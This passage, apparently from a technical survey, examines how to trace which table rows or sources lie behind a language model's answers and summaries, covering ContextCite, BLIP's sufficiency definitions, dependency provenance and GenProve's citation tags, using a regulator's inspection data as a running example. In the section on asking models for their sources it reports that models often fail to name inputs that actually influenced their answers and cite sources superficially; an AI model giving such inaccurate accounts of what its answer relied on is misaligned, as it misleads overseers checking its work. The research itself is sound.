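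| Faulty query | Mean time with I-Rex | Mean time without | Bugs found with I-Rex | Bugs found without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 12.85 minutes | 20.59 minutes | 1.13 of 2 | 1.18 of 2 |
| P2 | 19.12 minutes | 27.63 minutes | 1.91 of 3 | 1.85 of 3 |

Students with I-Rex finished about eight minutes sooner but found no more bugs. The time comparison is not entirely fair, because everyone who used I-Rex had chosen to use it and had already practised on the first query. The students also had the correct output, so they knew that something was wrong. An overseer usually has neither that output nor any warning, so the equal number of bugs matters more for oversight than the time saved.

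The study took place before AI tools were available to students. Hu and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could now call I-Rex to inspect the intermediate steps of a query. That might help with the missing starting point, since an agent could try far more rows than a person would, but they have not tested it.

### Questions with more than one right query

Some questions have several reasonable meanings, so a query can be right under one and wrong under another. Gong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for last quarter's total sales when the table has one column for gross sales and another for net sales. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by defining a query as correct if it always returns the answer the validator intended. Two validators who read the question differently can therefore both be right when one accepts a query and the other rejects it.

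Ambiguous questions are common even in benchmarks, where each question is supposed to have one answer. Jin and Zhu found ambiguity in 78 of the 498 BIRD examples and 18 of the 121 from Spider. One BIRD question asks which driver in the French Grand Prix had the slowest third lap, but doesn't specify the year or whether to return the driver's name or ID number. A system that chooses a different reading from the benchmark's is marked wrong, so some answers counted as errors in the published scores are defensible.

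The regulator's question is ambiguous too. "What their fines came to" could mean the fines for the failures in 2025, as assumed so far, or all the fines on record for those regions. On the second reading, the South's total is 800 and correctly includes i5, the row that had looked like proof of a mistake.

Provenance can show what depends on the choice of reading, but not which reading the official meant. If the software runs a query for each reading and compares the lineages, they differ only in i5. The software can then prompt the official to say whether the South's total should include Corby's fine from 2024, which is much easier than choosing between two SQL statements. This works only if the model has identified both readings. The published sentence should state the reading the official chooses, as in "the South was fined 500 for failed inspections in 2025".

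## Provenance when the model reads the rows itself

If the regulator pastes its eight rows into a prompt and the model answers without writing a query, the database definitions of provenance do not apply. Anyone who wants to know which rows the answer depends on has to work it out afterwards, usually by changing the input and seeing how the answer changes.

### Support, sufficiency and influence

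Without a query, "the rows behind the answer" can mean three things. Rows support an answer if a careful reader could conclude it from them. They are sufficient if the same model gives the same answer when given only those rows. They influenced the answer if the model would have answered differently without them.

For a positive query, the polynomial covers support, sufficiency and influence, but with a model these can differ. Suppose the model overlooks the year and writes that the South's fines for failed inspections in 2025 came to 800. No rows support this, since the correct total is 500. But s3, i4 and i5 are probably sufficient to produce the answer, because a model given only these rows may well make the same mistake. Row i5 influenced the answer, since without it the total would have been 500.

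In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which looks for sources that caused the model to write it. They point out that when a model misreads a fact, corroborative attribution might find nothing, but contributive attribution should find the misread fact. Contributive attribution is therefore useful for tracing mistakes, but an official looking for a source to cite in a published report needs one that supports the statement, whether or not the model relied on it.

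### Measuring influence by removing rows

ContextCite measures influence by deleting parts of the input, usually whole sentences, and checking how likely the model still is to write its original response. Let $v$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which sources stay in the context $C$. The quantity of interest is

$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q)$$

which is the probability that the model writes response $R$ to question $Q$ when it sees only the remaining sources $C_v$.

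Leaving out one source at a time, the obvious way to measure influence, fails when sources can replace each other. Suppose the model says that the North had a failed inspection in 2025. Either of Ashford's two failures is enough to support this, so removing one row at a time gives s1 all the influence and the failures none.

ContextCite avoids this by removing random groups of sources and fitting a linear model to the results, which gives each source a weight. If the model gave its answer with probability 1 whenever the remaining rows supported it, and with probability 0 otherwise, a linear fit would give s1 a weight of 0.75 and the two failures 0.25 each. The failures get 0.25 because i1 makes a difference only when s1 is present and i2 is not, which happens in a quarter of the random selections, and the same holds for i2 with the roles swapped. ContextCite fits the log-odds of the response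 and pushes small weights to zero, so its numbers would differ. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 random removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences, because only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement. The method needs the model's probabilities, which not every system makes available.

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) compares influence with citations. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answered 7,405 questions using ten retrieved documents for each, and cited its sources. It answered 53.5% of the questions correctly, while its citations scored 71.6% against the benchmark's list of supporting documents, so it often cited the right documents for an answer that counted as wrong.

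To measure influence, their system removes one document at a time and has the model answer again. They switched this off for the full run because of the cost, so their only evidence on influence comes from one question, whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two right documents. According to the system, one of these had little influence, while seven documents the model did not cite had a lot.

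This evidence is weaker than it looks because the influence score measures changes in the answer's wording and list of citations, not changes in meaning. The mean score over the ten documents was 0.97 out of a possible 1, so even the cited document with "little" influence must have scored at least 0.65. It fell below the cut-off only because the system sets the cut-off at the median of the ten scores or higher. Removing almost any document apparently made the model rephrase its answer, but that doesn't mean the document had mattered.

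### Asking the model for its sources

Asking the model which rows it used would be much simpler. How well this works depends on which of the three things you want to know.

Recent models are good at citing the evidence for their answers. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave 18 models questions with about 20 documents each. For the questions that a model answered correctly, they checked how much of the necessary evidence it cited. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 almost always cited it. When the answer depended on several documents, it cited 87.0% of the evidence on one dataset and 93.8% on another. The typical fault was citing too little. Someone checking an answer against a table would want links to individual cells, which *TraceBack* (2026) describes as a "largely unexplored" area. The paper provides 1,500 hand-annotated examples for testing such links.

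Lin and colleagues tested sufficiency. They took 500 questions from each of five collections, covering scientific papers, Wikipedia, contracts and medical research, and asked models to list the sentences behind each answer. They then repeated the question with only those sentences as input. gpt-4o-mini reproduced its answer in about 65% of cases, gpt-4o in 74% and gemini-2-flash in 53%. All three models are several generations old, and GPT-5.2's results on support suggest that current ones would do better. A good citation can also fail this test, because a passage that is clear to a person can still lack context that the model needs.

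Models are much worse at reporting influence, and this includes recent ones. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests an answer. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer, but gave it at most once in four attempts without the suggestion. Each response had to end with a line naming any information that the answer depended on:

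| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

A table row differs from a user's suggestion, and the results vary with the type of input. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B never named a suggestion that had influenced its answer. Tool outputs are closer to a database result, and it named 94% of those that had influenced its answer, but also 49% of those that had made no difference.

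Training can improve this. Zhou and colleagues reran the model without each piece of information, corrected the last line of its responses to match the outcome, and trained it on the corrected responses. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, and chance is 0.50. Zhou and colleagues still recommend rerunning the model without each source when the stakes are high.

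Two studies of older models are consistent with this. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was asked to name the document whose removal would change its decision the most, and it was right on 26% of 200 questions. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a citation can be superficial. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B correctly wrote that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

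Such planted words moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) offers a possible explanation: a citation can come from a separate process inside the model that runs in parallel with the writing of the answer. Citation by matching words would work badly on a table of figures, where the same number often appears in several cells.

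### BLIP's definitions

Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, searches for a small part of the input from which the model gives the same answer again, so it does not depend on the model's own account. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) had used the same idea for other black-box models in *What made you do this?*, looking for the smallest sets of input features that were enough for the same decision.

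Let $T$ be the input text, as a sequence of sentences or table rows, and let $A = L(T, Q)$ be the answer of model $L$ to question $Q$. The function $I(A, A')$ is true if two answers are identical or mean the same. A part $P$ of the text, with its sentences in their original order, can then have three properties:

- $P$ is a verifiable provenance if $I(A, L(P, Q))$ is true, so that the model gives an equivalent answer from $P$ alone.
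- $P$ is minimal if it is a verifiable provenance and removing any single sentence from it changes the answer.
- $P$ is strictly minimal if it is a verifiable provenance and no smaller part of it is one, however many sentences one removes.

These are definitions of sufficiency. The whole text always qualifies as a verifiable provenance, which is why size matters.

In a database, a strictly minimal provenance would be a minimal witness. The distinction between minimal and strictly minimal is unnecessary there for positive queries, because any part of the database that contains a witness is a witness too. A model offers no such guarantee, since an extra sentence can confuse it. Lin and colleagues therefore define two properties of a task, meaning a particular question, text and model:

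- The task is strongly monotonic if every part of $T$ that contains a verifiable provenance is itself a verifiable provenance.
- It is weakly monotonic if one can get from any verifiable provenance to the whole of $T$ by adding one sentence at a time, with a verifiable provenance at every step.

Their theorem states that in a weakly monotonic task every minimal provenance is also strictly minimal, but the proof has a gap. Given a smaller provenance inside a minimal one, the proof assumes that the steps leading up from the smaller one pass through the larger one, while the definition only requires them to reach $T$ by some route.

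A text of four sentences is enough for a counterexample. Suppose the model reproduces its answer from the whole text and from {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, but from no other part. The task is weakly monotonic, because adding one sentence at a time leads from {1} to {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4} and the whole text, and from {1, 2, 3} directly to the whole text. Yet {1, 2, 3} is minimal without being strictly minimal, since removing any one of its sentences changes the answer but sentence 1 alone reproduces it.

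Strong monotonicity does imply the result. If a minimal provenance contained a smaller one, we could remove a sentence that the smaller one does not use. The remaining sentences would still contain the smaller provenance and so reproduce the answer, which means the larger provenance was not minimal.

Lin and colleagues estimate that 88% to 94% of tasks are strongly monotonic, depending on the model, and 97% to 99% are weakly monotonic. The estimate for strong monotonicity is too high because they tried 100 random larger parts for each task and averaged the share that reproduced the answer. A task where 95 of the 100 did so counts as 95% in that average, although it is not strongly monotonic. Some of BLIP's minimal results may therefore contain a smaller provenance, but this does fairly little harm because the reader only gets a few more sentences than necessary.

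### Pruning and refining

A text of $n$ sentences has $2^n$ subsets of sentences, too many to test, so BLIP works in two phases.

The pruning phase quickly discards most of the text. BLIP divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and the answer, using either a numerical similarity measure or scores from a small language model. It can then add blocks from the top of the ranking until the model reproduces the answer, or use a binary search to find how few of the top blocks are enough. Adding blocks is more efficient when the answer needs only a few of them, so the recommended version starts that way and switches to the binary search after about eight blocks. Before each test, BLIP puts the blocks back in their original order, because a different order could change the meaning.

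The refinement phase makes the result minimal. Starting from the last sentence, BLIP removes one sentence at a time and reruns the question on the remaining text. It restores the sentence unless the answer is equivalent. BLIP repeats this until a complete pass removes nothing. For longer texts, it tries removing one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to single sentences whenever a removal changes the answer. Working from the end keeps the beginning of the prompt the same between tests, so the model can reuse earlier processing. As a result, finding the provenance takes only a little more processing than answering the original question.

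Suppose the regulator asks which regions had a failed inspection in 2025, and the model reads the rows correctly every time and answers "North and South". With only eight rows, BLIP can go straight to refinement:

| Row removed | Answer from the remaining rows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| i5 | North and South | leave out |
| i4 | North | put back |
| i3 | North and South | leave out |
| i2 | North and South | leave out |
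| i1 | South | put back |
| s3 | North | put back |
| s2 | North and South | leave out |
| s1 | South | put back |

The result is {s1, s3, i1, i4}. For the North it contains s1 and i1, which is one of the two sets in the why-provenance of "North". The result does not show that Ashford failed twice. If the table had listed the two failures in the opposite order, BLIP would have kept the other one.

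BLIP can also look for several minimal provenances, though it may not find them all. Lin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a question about the year a scientific paper appeared. Two passages give the paper's date, and a third is an entry in its reference list for a different paper from the same year. BLIP's test can't distinguish the third passage from the other two, but a person can recognize that it reproduces the answer without supporting it.

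### What 100% accuracy means

BLIP's provenance reproduced the model's answer in 100% of cases because BLIP accepts a part of the text only after the model has given an equivalent answer from it, and returns the whole text if no smaller part passes. The size of the provenance is more informative, averaging between 3% and 11% of the text on the five collections.

Even the 100% depends on a second judgement, because a language model decides whether two answers that are not identical mean the same. Lin and colleagues tested five models as judges on 2,000 pairs of texts, and they were right 90% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. If the judge accepts an answer that differs in meaning, BLIP discards a sentence that it should have kept. This error would not show up in the reported accuracy, which relies on the same kind of judge. For a name or a total, the regulator could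 require an exact match instead of using a judge.

The model also has to answer consistently. When the researchers asked each question 50 times, the most common answer accounted for 97% to 99.8% of the runs on average, so inconsistency is a minor problem.

None of this shows that the answer is right. If the model gives the South's total as 800 and makes the same mistake each time, BLIP can return s3, i4 and i5 as a verifiable provenance for 800. If the model skips i1 and gives the North's total as 600, BLIP may well return s1 and i2, the same misleading list that the query with the stray condition produced.

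Yes-or-no questions are another weak point, because a fragment has a fair chance of reproducing a "yes" by luck. If the model would say "yes" without any text, even an empty provenance meets the definition. About 71% of the questions about contracts were of this type.

### Finding the true rows

A better test is whether BLIP finds the rows that really determine the answer. For most texts nobody knows exactly which sentences those are, but two of the test collections consist of questions about tables, with the true rows on record. One is about films and the other about restaurants. Each has 100 questions on tables of about 64,000 tokens, half of which need one step of reasoning and half two or three. This is how often each method returned exactly the true rows:

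| Method | Films, one step | Films, more steps | Restaurants, one step | Restaurants, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Rows named by gpt-4o-mini | 62% | 58% | 72% | 73% |
| Rows named by gpt-4o | 64% | 62% | 74% | 79% |
| Rows named by gemini-2-flash | 83% | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Most similar rows, given the right number | 44% | 32% | 68% | 62% |

In the few cases where BLIP missed an exact match, it returned all the true rows plus some extra ones. Retrieving the most similar 10% of rows often included the true ones too, but it could give the reader 106 rows when one was enough.

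This is the strongest evidence for BLIP, and it directly concerns a model reading rows, but the conditions were probably favourable. The true rows would not normally reproduce a wrong answer, so such high figures suggest that the model answered nearly all of these questions correctly, whereas an overseer's real problem is wrong answers.

Lin and colleagues also asked eight people to judge BLIP's provenance for questions about four documents, and compared it with passages that a retrieval system had picked for their similarity. The participants rated how useful each was for supporting the answer, from 1 to 5, and said whether it contained the right amount of information:

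| Document | Usefulness, BLIP | Usefulness, retrieval | Right amount, BLIP | Right amount, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police report | 4.1 | 3.1 | 75% | 38% |
| Legal document | 5.0 | 3.1 | 100% | 25% |
| Scientific paper | 4.9 | 3.3 | 88% | 20% |
| Financial report | 5.0 | 2.8 | 63% | 0% |

The complaints show that the text sufficient for a model to produce an answer differs from the text a person needs to see that the answer is supported. In the police report, BLIP returned a passage that named a reporting officer under the heading of involved officers. This was enough for the model to list him among those who had used force, but the participants couldn't tell whether he had. In the financial report, BLIP kept a mention of Amazon that the model needed but the participants didn't, because they already knew which company the report was about.

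Without provenance, people typically ran about two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches, so a short, relevant passage must save them work. But the study measured their opinions of the passages, not whether they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

### An average with misleading provenance

Now suppose the regulator asks for the mean fine for failed inspections in 2025, and the model again reads and calculates correctly. The relevant fines are 400 (i1), 600 (i2) and 500 (i4), so the answer is 500.

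Row i4 alone reproduces this average, and so do i1 and i2 together. Both sets are strictly minimal, since i1 alone would give 400 and i2 alone 600. But an official who sees only i4 could wrongly think that the regulator issued one fine, and an official who sees only i1 and i2 could wrongly think that only Ashford failed.

The correct list, i1, i2 and i4, is a verifiable provenance, but BLIP can never return it because it isn't minimal. The answer stays the same without i4. If refinement starts from the full table, BLIP returns i1 and i2. If the pruning phase comes first, it may return i4 instead, since that row contains the number 500 and rows are ranked by similarity to the answer.

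Support, sufficiency and influence give different rows here, although the answer is correct:

| Question about the answer 500 | Rows |
|---|---|
| Which rows support it? | i1, i2 and i4 |
| Which rows are enough to reproduce it? | i4, or i1 and i2 |
| Which rows change it if removed one at a time? | i1 and i2 |

Removing random groups of rows works better than any single test. Under the same all-or-nothing assumption, a linear fit gives i1, i2 and i4 equal weights of 0.25, so the official would at least see all three.

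The average also fails the test for weak monotonicity. To get from i4 to the full table, one has to add either i1 or i2 before the other, and the mean is then 450 or 550. In principle, this failure could be a warning that the provenance is unreliable. But BLIP does not check for monotonicity when it answers a question, and Lin and colleagues' test can take up to 500 more calls to the model.

### Where the method applies

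Lin and colleagues acknowledge this limit, using the example of the numbers from 1 to 5, whose average is 3, the same as the average of the number 3 alone. They recommend BLIP for questions that positive relational algebra can express, for chains of such steps, and for totals that only grow as rows are added, such as counts and sums of positive numbers. Leaving out any positive fine lowers the sum, so BLIP must keep both i1 and i2 to reproduce the North's total of 1,000.

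A maximum also never falls when rows are added, but it needs more care. If the regulator asks for the highest fine in 2025, i2 alone reproduces the 600, but no single row can show that there wasn't a higher fine. Conditions on counts cause a similar problem, as in Lin and colleagues' example of a request for all officers whom a file mentions at most three times. A minimal provenance might include one mention of each officer, which can't show that the file mentions that officer no more than three times.

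They also exclude two cases where no correct provenance exists. One is an ambiguous question, such as a request for Amazon's revenue that doesn't specify a month, quarter or year. The other is a wrong answer, because no part of the text could lead a person to it. An overseer can often recognise an ambiguous question in advance, but they are usually still trying to find out whether the answer is wrong.

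BLIP also works less well when a question sets an exact condition on a column, because the similarity ranking can hardly distinguish a value of 4 from a 3 or a 5. For such questions, Lin and colleagues suggest having the model write SQL and using existing database provenance methods. The same approach suits the regulator's average, for which a database would return 500 with i1, i2 and i4 in its lineage.

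## Why a freely written summary has no exact provenance

For the average fine, the official could fall back on SQL. But if the regulator gives the model all eight rows and asks for a summary, the model might write, "Ashford is the main concern, and enforcement has tightened." Nobody can write a query for this sentence without first deciding what "concern" and "tightened" mean.

A text that a language model writes from many rows is a semantic aggregate. *Sema* (2026), which describes a database system with model-run steps, defines it as $M(\{t_1, \dots, t_n\}, e)$, a single call in which the model $M$ receives a whole set of rows and an instruction $e$ and returns one text. A semantic filter instead has the model judge each row of the table $T$ separately, and returns $\{t \mid t \in T \wedge M(t, e) = \text{True}\}$. The filter has simple provenance, even though a model does the judging,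 because each row's place in the result doesn't depend on any other row.

### The argument

The argument against exact provenance for summaries rests on three things that the database definitions require:

1. The computation has a fixed meaning, so there is a fact about what it should return for any given data.
2. It consists of steps, and the theory defines how each step uses each row.
3. Its output has parts, such as rows or cells, that one can trace separately.

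A query in positive relational algebra meets all three conditions, because the SQL determines the result, each operation has a rule for combining labels, and every result row has its own polynomial. A model that writes a summary meets none of them, so the definitions do not apply to its summary.

No list of rows can be the summary's exact lineage in the sense that {s1, i1, i2} is the exact lineage of the North's total. The summary may still be true, and an official may still be able to check it. Each of the three conditions faces a serious objection.

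### Repeatable output

A model that always picks the most probable next token can come close to being a fixed function, as definite as a query, because the same prompt should always give the same text. In Lin and colleagues' repeated runs, the exact wording was the same 93% to 99% of the time on average, but the answers were short, and a long summary would probably vary more.

Engineers can remove the remaining variation. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because of rounding, the sum depends slightly on that order. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, eliminated this effect and got identical output from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 runs. According to *Vosti* (2026), the software that schedules requests and stores earlier calculations must also behave consistently. *LLM-42*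 (2026) notes that operators still use such methods mainly for debugging and verification.

Repeatability lets a third party confirm that a given model wrote this summary from these rows, but it doesn't determine what the summary should say. If PostgreSQL returned 900 for the North, that would be a bug, because the SQL determines what the total must be. Nobody could show that the model had carried out "summarise" incorrectly if it wrote that Corby was the main concern, and rerunning the model wouldn't settle it. A more detailed instruction would help, such as "name the site with the highest total of fines in 2025", but that is a query in ordinary words, which the regulator could run as SQL.

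### Testing the model from outside

The second condition may look too strict, because some definitions of provenance don't refer to a computation's steps. *Provenance Models* (Glavic, 2024) describes several that treat the computation as a black box, which can be run but not inspected. These include the witness and the actual cause. A source row is an actual cause if certain other rows can be removed without losing the result, but removing that row as well would lose it.

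In the regulator's list of regions, i1 is an actual cause of "North", because once i2 is removed, "North" appears only if i1 is present. Anyone could check this by rerunning the query on parts of the database, without reading the SQL.

With only eight rows, the official could try the same tests on the model. However, the definitions require the output to be a set, so that a given item is either in it or not. Each subset of the rows would produce a differently worded summary, and someone would have to judge whether it still called Ashford the main concern.

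The result would be unreliable even with a perfect judge. Given only s1 and i1, a model might well call Ashford the main concern, because those rows mention no other site. The two rows would then count as sufficient for a comparison they cannot support.

### Provenance as dependency

Cheney, Ahmed and Acar (2007), in *Provenance as Dependency Analysis*, consider any change to the data, not only the removal of a row. By their definition, a part of the output depends on a part of the input if changing the input part may change the output part. In one of their examples, a query returns a negative average weight for some proteins because someone entered a weight of −700. The average depends on the weights that went into it and on the ID numbers used to select them, but not on the proteins' names.

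To make the definition precise, they give each part of the input a colour and let the computation pass colours on to the parts of its output. Write $x \equiv_c y$ if $x$ and $y$ are the same except in parts with the colour $c$. A computation $F$ is dependency-correct if, for every colour $c$,

$$x \equiv_c y \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \equiv_c F(y)$$

So whatever someone writes into the part of the input with colour $c$, only the parts of the output with that colour can change.

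For the regulator's totals, this covers more than lineage does. The North's total depends on the site cell of i4, because correcting "Corby" to "Ashford" there would raise the total to 1,500. It does not depend on the fine in i4, because changing that cell alone would not affect the North's total.

A result's colours are more informative when there are fewer of them. Giving every part of the output every colour is always dependency-correct but, as Cheney, Ahmed and Acar write, "tells us nothing about the function's behavior". The ideal is a minimal colouring, which becomes incorrect if any colour is removed.

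No program can find a minimal colouring for every query in the language studied. For any two queries, one can build a third that returns "yes" if their results are equal or if a separate yes-or-no input is "yes". This third query returns "yes" on all data exactly when the first two are equivalent, and its result needs no colours only in that case. A program that found minimal colourings could therefore decide whether any two queries in this language are equivalent, which is impossible.

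Software can only produce colourings that are correct but sometimes larger than necessary. The paper's method, for instance, colours the difference between a table and itself, although that difference is always empty.

This weakens the contrast between queries and models a little, since a computer may be unable to find the exact dependency provenance even for a query. But the overestimate for a query is usually still informative. For example, a count of all inspections gets no colour from any individual cell, because editing a cell does not change the number of rows.

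For a language model, the same method would give the useless colouring, in which every word of the summary has the colour of every cell, because the model computes each new word from all the text before it. A minimal colouring would probably not be much smaller. For example, if i3 recorded a failure with a fine of 50,000 instead of a pass, a sensible model would name Bexley as the main concern, so the sentence about Ashford depends on i3 too.

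Tests could not rule out such dependencies either. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) points out that one would have to test a complete black box on every possible input, because it could behave differently on any input left untested.

### Listing every row

The regulator could accept this and publish the full list, stating that the summary depends on all eight rows. Database researchers do much the same with a step whose workings they cannot see. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) describes a workflow in which several car dealers bid for a customer and a final step picks the lowest bid. The researchers can trace the final step in detail because it is an ordinary minimum. But each dealer calculates its bid with its own complex function, so they have to assume that the bid depends on all of the function's inputs.

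Such a record is correct, but it is too broad to answer the questions people ask. If someone asks whether a Honda Civic on the dealer's lot affected the sale of a VW Jetta, for example, the answer is always "possibly", because the record shows the bid depending on everything.

The list can also do harm if readers misunderstand it. *Validation and Inference of Schema-Level Workflow Data-Dependency Annotations* (2018) warns that lineage of this kind is often misleading or even incorrect, because many systems assume that a step used all its inputs for every output. An official who sees i3 in a list of sources will probably think that row i3 supports the summary, when the list shows only that the summary may depend on it.

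### Traces of the model's computation

Researchers with access to a model's internals can measure which parts of the prompt contributed most to a particular word. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (Silvello, 2026) cites work that uses a model's internal computations to detect false citations. A complete trace of these computations could perhaps replace the missing query steps.

A perfect trace would show what the sentence depended on, but the official also needs to know whether the rows justify it. With a query, the same record shows both, because the SQL states the rule for using the rows, whereas a model's rule is unknown. Suppose the model calls Ashford the main concern only because Ashford's rows come first, which is possible because row order can affect a model considerably. A perfect trace would lead to i1 and i2, which a careful analyst would also cite, so the official would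 have no reason to suspect that the conclusion depended on row order.

The summary depends on the model's training as well as the rows, because training shapes what the model treats as a "concern" at a site. Silvello describes existing methods of tracing an output to training data as expensive and approximate, and says they produce nothing like a scholarly citation. He also wants future models to preserve the link between the words they generate and the data behind them, whether that data came from training, retrieval or a tool.

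### Quoting, condensing and inferring

As for the third condition, a summary does have parts, namely its sentences, and a model could attach sources to each one as it writes. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, published in January 2026, train a model to do this and also to label how each sentence uses its sources. After every sentence, the model writes a tag with one or more triples. Each triple gives a document, a sentence in that document, and one of three relations:

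- Quotation: the answer copies the source or stays close to its wording.
- Compression: the answer condenses one or more source sentences.
- Inference: the answer states a conclusion that the source sentences support but do not state.

In a summary of the regulator's rows, "Corby's fine was 500" quotes row i4, "Ashford failed twice in 2025" compresses rows i1 and i2, and "Ashford is the main concern" is an inference. Quotation resembles where-provenance, and compression resembles lineage. Inference has a counterpart in databases only if someone has written the inference rule as a query.

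Wei and colleagues' dataset, ReFInE, consists of questions, source documents and answers with these tags. GPT-4o proposed the links, and three annotators removed malformed examples. Three experts then checked that the cited sentences supported the answer and that the relation was right. An answer averages about four tags and 7.64 triples, and quotation is the most common relation. They count 22,634 examples, although at about four tags per answer, their total of 11,467 tags would cover only about 2,900 answers.

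The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on tagged answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for text close to the reference answer and for matching triples. A triple counted as correct only if the document, sentence and relation all matched. The trained model, also called GenProve, scored 51.2 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both wrong and missing triples. The best of the 14 other models, GLM-4.5, scored 44.6, and GPT-5 scored 17.9.

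Three people also rated answers to 200 questions from 0 to 5. These are their average ratings for the text and for each relation:

| Model | Text | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.29 | 4.16 | 2.57 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 3.95 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 4.24 | 3.22 | 2.33 | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.15 | 3.59 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

The models wrote about equally well, so readers could not tell from the quality of the text how bad the links were. The human raters found inference to be the weakest relation for 9 of the 15 models, and a language model that judged the same qualities found it weakest for 12. Most of the others did worst at compression.

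The scores for inference are probably too low. If the reference used a relation and the model's answer did not, the model got 0 for that relation. A model that cited the right sentence but labelled the link "compression" could therefore get 0 for inference. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also more than a year old, and newer models very probably do better.

Improving the links can also make the answers worse. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only the triples, the F1 score rose to 60.3, but the answers resembled the reference answers much less.

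Better training would not make these tags exact provenance, because the model writes them itself and they also need checking. For "Ashford is the main concern", a tag might correctly list i1 and i2 as the basis of an inference. It would still leave out the measure that ranks Ashford first and the rows for Bexley and Corby, which the comparison also needs.

### What the tables can settle

The sentence about Ashford has several reasonable readings, and they do not all favour Ashford. Bexley passed its only inspection, so the choice is between two sites:

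| Possible meaning of "main concern" | Ashford | Corby | Site it picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most failed inspections in 2025 | 2 | 1 | Ashford |
| Highest total of fines, both years | 1,000 | 800 | Ashford |
| Most failed inspections, both years | 2 | 2 | tie |
| Highest share of inspections failed | 100% | 100% | tie |
| Most years with a failure | 1 | 2 | Corby |

Every number in the table has exact provenance, because a query can compute it. But the model did not record which measure it used, if it used one at all. An official who picks the first line and runs the query gets the provenance of their own interpretation, which may not be what the model based its words on.

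"Enforcement has tightened" has the same problem. From 2024 to 2025, recorded inspections rose from one to four, and the average fine for a failure rose from 300 to 500. But the share of inspections that ended in failure fell from 100% to 75%, which someone could take as a sign of leniency. Someone also has to decide how large a rise counts as tightening and whether a single inspection in 2024 is enough for a comparison. Software that checks such claims has to make these choices explicit. For example, *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) translates "multiple complaints" as at least two.

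Choosing a threshold is still not enough if "enforcement" means how strict the regulator is. The regulator may have adopted a tougher policy in January 2025, or its policy may have stayed the same and Corby's second offence was worse than its first. Both histories could leave the same eight rows. A query always returns the same result from the same rows, so no query over these tables can show which happened.

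The two halves of the sentence therefore divide up like this:

| | "Ashford is the main concern" | "Enforcement has tightened" |
|---|---|---|
| The rows settle it | Ashford had the most failures in 2025 | The average fine for a failure rose by 200 |
| Someone has to choose | Which measure matters, and how big a lead makes a site the "main" concern | How large a rise counts, and from how many inspections |
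| No query can determine it | How dangerous the failures were | Whether the regulator became stricter |

An official could publish the first line with exact provenance, and the second after stating the choices. For the third, the regulator would need other evidence, such as inspectors' reports or a record of policy changes.

### Selection, emphasis, order and omission

Suppose now that the model avoids vague words and writes only sentences that the rows fully support. It could still produce either of these summaries:

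- "Ashford failed both its inspections in 2025, with fines of 1,000. Corby failed once that year, with a fine of 500."
- "Corby failed in both 2024 and 2025, and its fine rose from 300 to 500. Ashford has no failures on record before 2025."

A reader with one inspector to send would probably choose Ashford after the first summary and Corby after the second. In both summaries, every link from a sentence to its rows would be correct. The last sentence is true only because the table has no 2024 inspection of Ashford, which the summary does not mention.

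If ten true statements about a database are worth making and a summary has room for three, there are 120 ways to choose them. Counting the order gives 720, and order matters because readers tend to assume that the most important point comes first. Wording also adds emphasis. "Only one site passed" reports the same fact as "one site passed" but stresses that the number is low.

A reader can inspect and object to how a query selects and orders rows, because the WHERE line determines which rows count and an ORDER BY line determines which come first. A summary contains no explicit rules for either. Why-not provenance can show which condition kept i1 out of a total, but nothing comparable can explain why the first summary leaves out Corby's failure in 2024. Wei and colleagues list such omissions among the risks of their own method, since a model can give correct sources for every sentence and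 still omit evidence against its conclusion.

Software can at least list the rows that no sentence cites. For the first summary, these are inspections i3 and i5, and i5 is the Corby failure that would change a reader's impression. In a database with thousands of inspections, the list would include nearly all of them and would not show which ones mattered. Taking part of the selection away from the model would probably work better. The regulator could have a query print the same few figures for every site above each summary, including the number of failures in each year, so that readers would see Corby's record whatever the model wrote.

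## Checking a summary one claim at a time

An official can check whether the data support a model's summary even if they cannot find out how the model produced it. They start from the finished text and check each claim separately against the data. This can show that the rows support a claim, but not that the model relied on those rows.

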